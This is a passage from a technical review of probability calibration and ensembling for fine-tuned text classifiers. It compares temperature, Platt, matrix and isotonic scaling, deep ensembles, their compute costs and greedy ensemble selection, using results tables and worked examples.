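More flexible corrections can treat classes or confidence levels differently. Platt scaling, for two classes, adds an offset to the scaled logit. Vector scaling gives each of *K* classes its own multiplier and offset, so there are 2*K* numbers to fit. Matrix scaling replaces the logits *z* with *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a full matrix, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones. This requires fitting *K*(*K* + 1) numbers, which is 12 for three classes and 40,200 for 200.

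Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose a classifier gives four validation posts probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of being violations, and all but the second are violations. The second post breaks the rising pattern, so the method pools it with the first and assigns both 50%. It assigns 100% to the other two. A new post with a prediction of 0.85 might get 100%, and if it is harmless, its loss is infinite. With more than two classes, researchers usually fit one step function per class and rescale the results to sum to 1.

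Guo and colleagues compared these methods on small neural networks. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for their four text datasets and one set of bird photographs.

| Dataset (classes) | Validation examples | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 872 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Film reviews (5) | 1,101 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
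| Reuters news (8) | 1,097 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| News posts (20) | 2,259 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Birds (200) | 2,897 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 21.1 | 5.2 |

Matrix scaling works only when there are few classes. On the bird dataset it fits about 14 parameters per validation photograph, so it can fit chance patterns in the validation set that don't recur in the test set. Vector scaling gave almost the same result as a single temperature because its fitted multipliers were nearly equal.

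Newer work shows that a more flexible correction can outperform a single temperature if it is regularized. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,365 experiments with models for tabular data. Plain matrix scaling made the NLL worse on almost half of the 65 datasets. The paper's version first applies a temperature, then fits a matrix with a penalty for departing from that solution. The penalty weakens as the validation set grows, so with little data the method stays close to a single temperature. This method lowered the NLL by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.015 for the temperature alone.

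*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. The penalized matrix method again ranked first for problems with more than two classes, while plain matrix scaling barely improved on a single temperature. Isotonic regression and other methods that fit a step function often lowered the ECE but did poorly on the Brier score, partly because they give different inputs the same probability. This makes the good isotonic results on film reviews in the table above less convincing. None of these experiments used language models, so the ranking may not hold for fine-tuned ones.

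For two classes, the extra offset in Platt scaling can improve calibration a great deal. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrected the confidence that small models state in words. On science questions, Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 69 points. A temperature reduced it to 26 and Platt scaling to 3. The model was almost always certain and seldom right, which a temperature alone can't correct. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) likewise found a single temperature generally ineffective, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression gave similar results. Both cases are harder than calibrating a fine-tuned classifier that is right 90% of the time, but an offset takes little effort to try.

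The drawback is that an offset can change verdicts. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form *Wz* + *b* that never changes a verdict, and they recommend it over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers. But some changed verdicts are improvements, for instance when a classifier flags too many posts because violations were more common in its training data.

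### How many labelled texts it takes

In the example of the ten posts, the corrected confidence equals the accuracy on the validation texts, so it has the same uncertainty. With ten texts and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 13 percentage points, so a temperature of 2.12 based on ten posts is very unreliable.

Very accurate classifiers need more validation texts, because fitting the temperature requires some mistakes. If the validation set contains none, the NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted temperature makes the classifier completely certain. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fitted temperatures on as few as 14 texts in its smallest runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has a 49% chance of getting all 14 right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping the temperature at 1 or above, or smoothing the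 labels slightly. Fitting on the training texts, where a fine-tuned model makes few mistakes, would cause the same problem.

Temperature scaling gets most of its benefit from a few labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a separate correction for each type of decision a model makes. Temperature scaling gave an average ECE of 8.9 points with 10 labelled items per type and 7.8 with 320. Platt scaling gave a lower ECE from 40 items per type onwards, reaching 4.6 points with 320. Temperature scaling needed 10 items per type to bring the ECE below 65% of its original value, while Platt scaling needed 20 and isotonic regression needed 80.

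More labels still help when the goal is a very low ECE. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), which used an image classifier, the ECE after temperature scaling was 2.4 points with 250 labelled images and 1.1 with 5,000. Nearly all of that improvement came within the first 2,500 images.

*Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (2026) tested a method that varies the temperature from one example to another, and recommends simpler methods, such as a single temperature, when there are fewer than about 100 labelled examples. This rule seems reasonable for text too. With several hundred texts and only a few classes, a team can also fit Platt scaling or penalized vector scaling and compare its NLL with that of the single temperature on held-out texts.

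### Unrepresentative texts and labels

Using a temperature from another source can make calibration worse than using none, as happened with the guard models in the previous section. Jin and colleagues fitted temperatures on data from another domain and tested them on exam questions. The ECE fell for two of their four models but rose for the other two, from 17.8 to 25.1 points for Llama 3.1 and from 5.8 to 9.5 for Vicuna.

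Majority-vote labels can also mislead because they hide disagreement among readers. If six of ten readers call a tweet negative and four call it neutral, the tweet is labelled negative. A temperature fitted to such labels makes confidence match the chance of agreeing with the majority, which is higher than the share of readers who agree. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the effect on BERT-large, using sentence pairs with many annotators. Judged against the annotators' votes, the temperature fitted to majority labels gave a Brier score of 0.318, while the best temperature for those votes gave 0.265.

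Adding more texts with majority labels doesn't fix this. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found, in tests on images, that the error of ordinary temperature scaling didn't shrink as the validation set grew from 5% to 100% of its full size. Methods that used the individual votes did well with 5% to 10% of the images and needed only a few votes per image. Whether a team needs these methods depends on what it wants to predict. If a platform's final decision is itself a majority vote, ordinary temperature scaling is fitted to the right target.

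### The baseline for costlier methods

An overconfident model can have such a high negative log-likelihood (NLL) that almost any softening of its probabilities seems like a large improvement. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* fine-tuned Qwen2-7B with LoRA on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On the commonsense questions that the model got wrong, its average NLL was 17.7, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about one in fifty million.

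The next table compares the NLL of four methods on three of the datasets. BLoB is a form of LoRA that learns a distribution over the added weights and averages the predictions from several random draws.

| | Uncorrected model | One temperature | Two-model ensemble | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 2.075 | 0.496 | 1.682 | 1.347 |
| Commonsense questions | 2.557 | 0.525 | 1.925 | 0.361 |
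| Reading comprehension | 0.340 | 0.268 | 0.319 | 0.247 |
| Approximate inference cost | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The model corrected with one temperature beat the ensemble on all six datasets, with half the compute at inference. The ensemble would have looked like a clear success if it had been compared only with the uncorrected model. But comparing it with the corrected model isn't quite fair, since nobody had fitted a temperature to the ensemble, and its members were presumably overconfident too.

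The paper's own method, which adds a small second model, cut the NLL on the hard science questions from 2.075 to 0.469, but one temperature on the large model alone accounts for 98% of that reduction. On the other datasets the share was between 90% and 98%. The second model improved on the temperature every time, but by far less than the full reduction suggests.

BLoB had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on five of the six datasets, so a method that needs more compute can be worth using. To show that the extra models help, a study has to compare that method with the single model after fitting a temperature to each. Otherwise, any improvement could come from lower confidence instead.

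## What averaging many classifiers gains and what it costs

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks trained separately on the same task. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended five networks as a default, each trained on the full training set with its own random starting weights and order of examples. They got worse results when they trained each network on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

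On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.959 for one network, 0.867 for two, 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten. Adding the second network produced more than half of the total reduction, and adding the last five produced about an eighth.

### Where the differences between members come from

Averaging classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Networks trained from scratch begin with random weights in every layer. Fine-tuned language models usually begin with the same pretrained weights, so only the new classification layer or the added LoRA matrices can start at random. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, argue that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint therefore tend to end up with similar weights, and that combining them helps much less than combining networks trained from scratch. The evidence they cite comes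 mostly from image classifiers.

A team can get more variety by changing the training settings or by starting from different pretrained models. The public collection of Pineda Arango and colleagues varies both. Heiss and colleagues point out that people usually choose such settings without considering how much the resulting models will disagree. The amount of disagreement in an ensemble is therefore partly accidental.

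### What averaging guarantees

Suppose *M* members give the true class of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$. The function −ln *p* is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(-\ln p_m\right)$$

The left side is the ensemble's loss on the text, and the right side is the members' mean loss. The inequality holds for every text, so the ensemble's NLL on a dataset is never higher than its members' mean NLL.

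The ensemble's NLL can still be higher than that of its best member. The three models that gave the coffee tweet probabilities of 0.79, 0.55 and 0.40 for "negative" have losses of 0.236, 0.598 and 0.916 if that label is right, with a mean of 0.583. The ensemble's probability is 0.58 and its loss is 0.545, which is slightly below the mean but more than twice the first model's loss.

The same can happen over a whole dataset. If one model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on every text and another gives it 0.6, their NLLs are 0.105 and 0.511. Averaging their probabilities gives an NLL of 0.288, which is worse than the first model's alone. But suppose each model gives the true class 0.9 on half the texts and 0.3 on the other half, and each does well on the half where the other does badly. Both have an NLL of 0.655, while their average gives the true class 0.6 on every text and has an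 NLL of 0.511.

An ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' mean score by exactly the variance of the members' probabilities, as Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* In the last example, with two classes, the members' mean score is 0.25 and the ensemble's is 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the distance from each member's probability to the average. The variance doesn't depend on the labels, so a team can measure this gain on unlabelled texts, but the measurement doesn't show whether the ensemble beats its best member.

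Averaging classifiers' probabilities does not guarantee better accuracy. If three two-class models give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong.

### Averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever the members favour different classes. This helps calibration if the members are overconfident.

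Suppose two classifiers label forum posts as allowed or not allowed, with both classes equally common. Each classifier is right on 80% of the posts in each class, and within a class their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of posts and are right on 94% of those. On the other 32%, their average gives 50% to each class. The table compares the results when both always report 80% confidence, which makes them calibrated, and when both always report 95%.

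| Members' confidence | ECE of each member | ECE of the average | NLL of each member | NLL of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 9.6 points | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| 95% | 15 points | 0.6 points | 0.640 | 0.374 |

Averaging the calibrated members produces an underconfident ensemble, because the average probability is still 80% on posts where their shared label is right 94% of the time. Averaging the overconfident members produces an almost perfectly calibrated ensemble. Averaging improves the NLL in both cases because it separates the posts on which the members agree from the rest. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the calibrated members' average would raise 80% to 94% and bring its NLL down to 0.374 as well.

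Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive the size of this effect for two classes. They take a model's Brier score and subtract the score it would have if its own probabilities were true. The difference, *D*, is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an average of *M* models,

$$D_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D_m - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\left[(p_i - p_j)^2\right]$$

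The last term is positive whenever two members differ, so an average of calibrated but different models is always underconfident. In the forum example with members at 80%, the term is 0.058.

Most fine-tuned classifiers are overconfident, so averaging usually improves their calibration. But averaging can worsen calibration if training has already made the classifiers underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained image classifiers on blended images and labels, which made them underconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 7.3 points for one network to 12.4 for four and 13.9 for fifteen, even as the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Label smoothing could plausibly have the same effect on an ensemble of text classifiers.

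### Scaling before or after averaging

A team can apply temperature scaling to an ensemble by scaling each member separately and then averaging, or by averaging first and fitting one temperature to the result. Rahaman and Thiery compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy and ECE are in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
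| Average of networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| One network, scaled | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average of networks, then scaled | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Scaling the members before averaging them made each one nearly calibrated but left the ensemble badly underconfident, with a higher NLL than no scaling at all. Giving all members one shared temperature, chosen to minimize the NLL of their average, worked about as well as averaging first and then scaling. This shared temperature leaves the members slightly overconfident.

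The results for text are different. In the tests of Heiss and colleagues, scaling the members before averaging was among the worst methods on ECE, as Rahaman and Thiery would predict, but it did better overall than scaling the average on every other score, including the NLL. The likely reason is that scaling the members can change how texts rank by the ensemble's confidence. Suppose two models give one text 99% and 60% for the same class, and both give another text 80%. The averages are 79.5% and 80%, so the ensemble is slightly less confident about the first text. Scaling each member with a temperature of 2 changes the averages to 73% and 67%, which reverses the order. Scaling the average instead can never change the order when there are only two classes.

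A team can combine the two corrections by scaling the members, averaging them, and then fitting another temperature to the average. This should remove most of the underconfidence, and it takes a little more validation data but no extra forward passes.

### Comparing ensembles at equal calibration

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compare ensembling methods only after giving each its best temperature, because a change in confidence alone can improve the NLL. They fit the temperature on one half of the test set and score the other half, then swap the halves, so no temperature is scored on the images used to fit it. They do this for five random splits and average the results.

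Temperature scaling can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, giving each ensemble member a differently cropped copy of the photograph made the ensemble's NLL worse before temperature scaling but better afterwards. Ashukha and colleagues also warn against using AUROC to compare how well different models detect their own mistakes. The models make different mistakes, so the detection problem differs for each one, and an ensemble might score lower than one of its members because it has corrected the easy errors.

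They then measured several substitutes for deep ensembles that take less computation, by finding how many independently trained networks would give the same NLL at the best temperature. Some train one network and randomly perturb it at inference, for instance by switching off some of its units. Many of these needed dozens of forward passes to match an ensemble of only a few independent networks. Methods that save several networks during one long training run did much better on small images. The gain seems to depend on how different the members are, so many passes through near-copies of one network add little.

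The stored text predictions can be used for a similar comparison of five models with fifty. The table gives the NLLs that Heiss and colleagues report for four of the full-size datasets, before and after fitting one temperature to the average.

| | Five | Five, scaled | Fifty | Fifty, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| News articles | 0.168 | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
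| Film-review sentences | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.113 |
| Full film reviews | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.104 |

Temperature scaling helps the ensembles of five much more than the ensembles of fifty, which were already close to their best temperature. It removes about two thirds of the gap between them on film-review sentences and about a quarter on tweets. The larger ensemble still has the lower NLL on 10 of the 12 datasets, counting the versions with a tenth of the training data, and is slightly worse on the other two. Better-scaled confidence therefore explains some, but not all, of the apparent benefit of using fifty models.

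### Could one larger model do as well?

A team could use the same computation for a single larger model. Abe and colleagues agree that ensembles outperform their individual members but argue that the benefit is not unique to ensembles. They compared an ensemble of four copies of a small image classifier with one wider network that had about the same Brier score. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two helped on largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a new test set, about what one would expect between two ensembles of equal quality.

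They also tested the common belief that ensembles cope better with distribution shift. Across well over a hundred single networks, performance on familiar images largely predicted performance on new ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, so an ensemble had about the same NLL on new images as a single network with the same NLL on familiar images. Mixing different architectures didn't change this.

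They also examined whether disagreement among members signals unfamiliar input. Members did disagree more on unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain about those images. Among images with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was nearly the same whether the images were familiar or not. For these networks, disagreement therefore added little information beyond the members' own probabilities.

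*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) combined three models at a time, including fine-tuned ones, and found that the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than individual models, whatever correction the researchers applied. This result doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues, because the study compared the ensembles with their own members.

A better reply is practical. Training one model to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, as Abe and colleagues themselves point out. A team that has tried twenty learning rates already has twenty models and can combine some of them without further training. It may also already be using the largest model it can fine-tune. But larger pretrained language models are easy to download, and members fine-tuned from one checkpoint may differ too little to help much. Both points make the objection stronger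 for text classifiers than for the image networks of 2022.

Evidence from language models suggests that the answer depends on relative prices. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested three sizes of prompted models that grade other models' answers, and combined up to eight judgements. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Judgements combined | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
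|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7 | 64.8 | 52.3 |
| 2 | 77.3 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 68.1 |
| 8 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 71.4 |

Two judgements from the middle model are together more accurate than one from the largest, so using the middle model is better if it costs less than half as much per judgement. The smallest model needs eight judgements to come close to the accuracy of one from the largest. These figures measure only accuracy, and the judges were not fine-tuned classifiers. A fair test for fine-tuned classifiers would compare one larger model with an ensemble of smaller ones that uses the same total computation, measuring the NLL of each after temperature scaling.

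### What an ensemble costs

The models need to be trained only once, but this takes a lot of computation. According to Heiss and colleagues, fine-tuning the models in the public collection took 3,800 GPU hours. Choosing ensemble members and correcting their probabilities took less than 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, even with 112,000 validation texts.

An ensemble needs extra computation for every text it classifies. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that memory and computation both grow in proportion to the number of members, since each has its own weights and needs its own forward pass. This probably explains why ensembles of larger language models tend to be small. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), which studied models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, used an ensemble of only three members as a baseline. Members that share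 most of their weights, such as LoRA adapters on one base model, can save memory but may still each need a forward pass.

Growth is proportional only when all members are the same size. When sizes differ, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) is a better measure than the number of members. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads. The next table applies this rule to a 50-token tweet, with two-byte weights. The last column matters when all members run at the same time, each on its own processor.

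| | Members | Memory | Operations in total | Operations of the slowest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model of 770 million weights | 1 | 1.5 GB | 77 billion | 77 billion |
| That model and one of 110 million | 2 | 1.8 GB | 88 billion | 77 billion |
| Five models of 110 million | 5 | 1.1 GB | 55 billion | 11 billion |
| Fifty models of 110 million | 50 | 11 GB | 550 billion | 11 billion |

The ensemble of five takes less computation to run than the single large model. Adding a small second model to the large one raises the computation by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues give a real example from image classification, where adding a network that needs 1.6 billion operations per image to one that needs 15 billion raises the computation by 11%.

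If the members run one after another, their delays add up, but in parallel the ensemble takes only about as long as its slowest member, so even fifty small models could respond faster than one large one. The total computation is the same, though, and all fifty passes use processors that a busy moderation platform could use for other posts.

The number of weights can also be a poor guide to computation. The smallest model in the public collection, ALBERT-Large, has 17 million weights, but it uses the same layer's weights 24 times. It takes little memory but needs nearly as much computation per token as BERT-Large, which has about 340 million weights. The number of operations doesn't exactly determine running time either, because hardware runs some designs more efficiently than others, so Zhou and colleagues also measure how many images each pair of models can process per second.

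An ensemble of fifty models can need fewer than fifty forward passes per text, because greedy selection may add the same model several times, which increases its weight in the average without requiring another pass. On two of the full-size datasets, including the encyclopedia entries, there are only 25 models to choose from. An ensemble built in fifty additions therefore needs at most 25 passes per text on those datasets, so it takes at most about five times as much compute as five distinct models of similar size, rather than ten times.

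## Choosing a small ensemble by greedy selection

Greedy selection builds an ensemble one model at a time, always adding the model that most improves the average so far. For a team that has fine-tuned a hundred classifiers, this can work better than averaging the five with the best validation scores, because those five may make nearly the same mistakes. *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (Caruana et al., 2004) developed the method for libraries of thousands of models trained with different algorithms and settings.

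### The algorithm

The procedure needs the true labels of the validation texts and each model's stored probabilities for them.

1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For every model in the library, compute the validation score that the ensemble would have with that model added.
3. Add the model with the best score, and leave it in the library so that a later step can add it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of additions, such as 5 or 50.
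5. Give each model a weight equal to its share of the additions.

When the score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), step 2 is a short calculation. Suppose the ensemble already has *t* additions, and $S_i$ is the sum of the probabilities they gave to the true class of text *i*. Adding model *m*, which gave that class a probability of $p_{m,i}$, would result in an NLL of

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{S_i + p_{m,i}}{t+1}$$

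Greedy selection doesn't require running any model again. With 125 models, 50 additions and 5,000 validation texts, the software computes about 31 million logarithms, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most.

A model that accounts for three of five additions has a weight of 0.6, but it still processes each new text only once.

Caruana and colleagues point out that the same procedure can optimize other scores, including accuracy. The score matters, as a small example shows.

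### An example with three models

The table gives the probabilities that three models assign to the true class of three validation texts.

| Model | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.838 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.877 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.922 |

A and B are the two best models, but they fail on the same text. Their average has an NLL of 0.857, which is worse than A's alone. Greedy selection also begins with A, but then tries every possible partner. The next table shows the NLL each candidate would give at each step.

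| Addition | With A | With B | With C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.838 | 0.877 | 0.922 | A |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.857 | 0.646 | C |
| 3 | 0.639 | 0.655 | 0.693 | A |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.646 | C |
| 5 | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.670 | A |

The second choice is C, the worst model on its own, because it does well where A does badly. The third is A again, which raises A's weight from one half to two thirds. The fourth addition raises the NLL slightly from 0.639, because none of the three candidates lowers it, but the fifth brings it down to 0.637. No other weighting of these models gives a lower NLL to three decimals. After five additions, the ensemble has only two distinct members, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

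If there are two classes, A and the final ensemble both label the first two texts correctly and the third wrongly, so the improvement is entirely in the probabilities. Selecting by accuracy would have given no reason to add C.

### The collection of fine-tuned models

Pineda Arango and colleagues compared greedy selection with simpler methods on their public collection of stored predictions. They fine-tuned ALBERT-Large (17 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million), BERT-Large (336 million), BART-Large (400 million) and T5-Large (770 million). For each model they tried five learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.005, and five LoRA ranks, from 8 to 128, which makes 125 combinations in total. They trained every combination on each of six datasets, once with all the training texts and once with a tenth of them.

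| Dataset | Classes | Validation texts | Test texts | Models, all data | Models, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 125 | 125 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 2 | 13,470 | 10,776 | 125 | 125 |
| Tweets | 3 | 5,497 | 3,534 | 100 | 100 |
| SetFit (sentence pairs) | 3 | 78,541 | 62,833 | 25 | 100 |
| News | 4 | 24,000 | 7,600 | 99 | 120 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 112,000 | 70,000 | 25 | 65 |

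In SetFit, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The collection contains 1,134 fine-tuned models. Some combinations are missing because those runs exceeded the available memory.

### Greedy selection against simpler methods

The next table gives the test NLL of eight methods on the full-size datasets. Random-5 averages five models drawn at random, Top-5 averages the five with the best validation scores, and "all models" averages the whole library with equal weights.

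| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets | SetFit | News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best | 0.1475 | 0.2037 | 0.6225 | 0.8154 | 0.2085 | 0.0497 |
| Random-5 | 0.2856 | 0.2959 | 0.6763 | 0.8871 | 0.5032 | 0.0644 |
| Random-50 | 0.3483 | 0.3447 | 0.6466 | 0.6728 | 0.5706 | 0.0492 |
| Top-5 | 0.1193 | 0.1468 | 0.5822 | 0.7175 | 0.1768 | 0.0424 |
| Top-50 | 0.1179 | 0.1275 | 0.5181 | 0.6997 | 0.1796 | 0.0484 |
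| All models | 0.1561 | 0.1685 | 0.5143 | 0.5541 | 0.2461 | 0.0433 |
| Greedy-5 | 0.1150 | 0.1389 | 0.5085 | 0.5413 | 0.1751 | 0.0383 |
| Greedy-50 | 0.1031 | 0.1167 | 0.4769 | 0.5290 | 0.1582 | 0.0358 |

Greedy-50 has the lowest NLL on all six datasets and on the six versions with less training data. Greedy-5 comes second on eleven of the twelve, and on the other, full SST-2, Top-50 also beats it. Across the twelve, Greedy-5 achieves 66% to 96% of Greedy-50's improvement over the single best model.

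The share of texts that each method gets wrong, in percent, tells a different story.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets | SetFit | News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best | 3.62 | 3.96 | 20.12 | 18.98 | 4.62 | 0.77 |
| Random-5 | 5.07 | 5.42 | 19.25 | 23.83 | 5.74 | 1.39 |
| Random-50 | 3.87 | 5.29 | 18.98 | 19.65 | 5.58 | 1.10 |
| Top-5 | 3.28 | 3.59 | 19.21 | 18.46 | 4.55 | 0.76 |
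| Top-50 | 3.70 | 4.11 | 18.85 | 19.89 | 5.25 | 1.10 |
| All models | 3.92 | 4.44 | 18.89 | 18.96 | 5.33 | 0.87 |
| Greedy-5 | 3.21 | 3.77 | 19.53 | 18.46 | 4.59 | 0.74 |
| Greedy-50 | 3.21 | 3.76 | 18.72 | 18.43 | 4.59 | 0.75 |

Top-5 and Greedy-5 are about equally accurate. Counting the smaller versions too, Greedy-5 makes fewer errors on six datasets, Top-5 on five, and they tie on one. But Greedy-5 has the lower NLL on all twelve, sometimes by a wide margin. A likely reason is that the top five are often near-copies. The LoRA rank hardly affected results at low learning rates, so five versions of one model that differ only in rank could easily be the top five. Greedy selection is less likely to add near-copies because they improve the ensemble very little.

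Going from 5 to 50 additions also improves the probabilities much more than the predicted labels. On full IMDB, both greedy ensembles misclassify about 800 of the 25,000 test reviews, although the NLL falls from 0.1150 to 0.1031. A difference in confidence alone could produce that drop. Greedy-50 makes clearly fewer mistakes only on the tweets, and the difference there is only 29 out of 3,534.

Random selection does badly because the library contains failed runs. On DBpedia with a tenth of the data, Random-5 misclassifies 32% of entries, against less than 1% for the single best model. Random-50 has an error rate of only 0.8% there, but its NLL is 0.39, about six times that of the single best model. Averaging good and failed models can produce this combination of low error and high NLL. If a third of the members give all 14 classes the same probability and the others give the true class 99%,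 the average still ranks the true class first but gives it only 68%, for an NLL of 0.38.

A temperature below 1 would repair much of that damage. Pineda Arango and colleagues fitted no temperatures, so greedy selection scores better in their comparison partly because it finds a mixture whose confidence is already about right. The single best model would probably also score better after temperature scaling.

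The same caution applies to their finding that an ensemble trained on less data can beat a single model trained on more. On every dataset, Greedy-50 with a tenth of the training texts has a lower NLL than the best single model with all of them, but it has a lower error rate only on DBpedia and SetFit. The difference on DBpedia is about seven entries out of 70,000. On SetFit the error rates are 12.5% for the ensemble and 19.0% for the single model, but the two libraries contain different models. The 25 models for full SetFit all appear to be GPT-2, while the smaller version also has BART-Large, which on its own gets 13.4% wrong after training on a tenth of the data, already fewer errors than the best single model trained on all of it.

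### How many models Greedy-50 really uses

Greedy-50 must repeat models on full DBpedia and full SetFit, where only 25 are available, and it may repeat them on the other datasets too. Pineda Arango and colleagues don't report how many distinct models their greedy ensembles contain, but the predictions are public, so anyone can rerun the selection and count them.

Heiss and colleagues' estimate that Greedy-50 takes about ten times as much compute to run as Greedy-5 is therefore a ratio of additions, not of distinct models. If Greedy-5 chose four distinct models and Greedy-50 chose twenty, all the same size, the compute ratio would be five. The ratio could also exceed ten, because Greedy-5 can repeat models too. If it chose two distinct models, as in the three-model example, and Greedy-50 chose thirty, the ratio would be fifteen.

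Some members of a large greedy ensemble may contribute very little. A model added in one of fifty selection steps has a weight of 0.02, and removing it changes any class probability by at most about two percentage points. A team could drop such models and check how much the validation NLL rises. The check is necessary because a drop from 0.03 to 0.01 in the probability of the true class is only two percentage points but adds 1.1 to the loss on that text.

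### Overfitting to the validation set

Greedy selection can fit chance patterns in the validation set. In the three-model example, C's selection depends on one text. If texts of that kind make up 5% of new texts instead of a third, the ensemble after five additions has an expected NLL of 0.449 on new texts, more than double the 0.215 of A alone.

A large library increases the risk because, at every step, the procedure takes the best of up to 125 validation scores, and the best score is likely to be partly due to luck. The risk is greatest for the first few additions, when each new model changes the average a lot.

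One of several safeguards for greedy selection is to let it add the same model more than once. Without repeats, the third addition in the example would have to be B, which would raise the NLL from 0.646 to 0.655. In a real library, selection without repeats would run out of good models and have to add worse ones.

Another safeguard is to start from the best few models instead of an empty ensemble, so that a lucky early choice has less influence. This makes little sense for a very small ensemble, since starting Greedy-5 with the best five models would give Top-5. A team can also run the selection several times, each time on a random part of the library, and average the resulting ensembles. This makes the result more stable but usually adds distinct models, so the final ensemble takes more compute to run.

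Overfitting doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in the text collection. Greedy-50 had a lower NLL than Greedy-5 on all twelve test sets, and it would have done worse on some of them if the later additions had mostly fitted noise. The collection's full-size validation sets contain at least 5,000 texts, however, so these results don't show what would happen with 200.

The validation set must also be separate from the training set. In *Regularized Neural Ensemblers*, Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers on the two sets combined, then chose among them using the same data. The single model chosen this way had an NLL 28% higher than one chosen on separate validation texts. This is consistent with the selection favouring models that had memorized their training texts.

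Fitting a temperature on the same validation texts causes a milder problem. The selected ensemble's losses on those texts are slightly too low, so the fitted temperature may be too low as well. Heiss and colleagues reused the validation set for both steps, which is probably harmless with thousands of texts. With a few hundred, it would be safer to set some aside for fitting the temperature. Heiss and colleagues also propose applying temperature scaling to the individual models before selecting among them, so that a good model isn't rejected for overconfidence, which is easy to correct.

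### Weights that change from text to text

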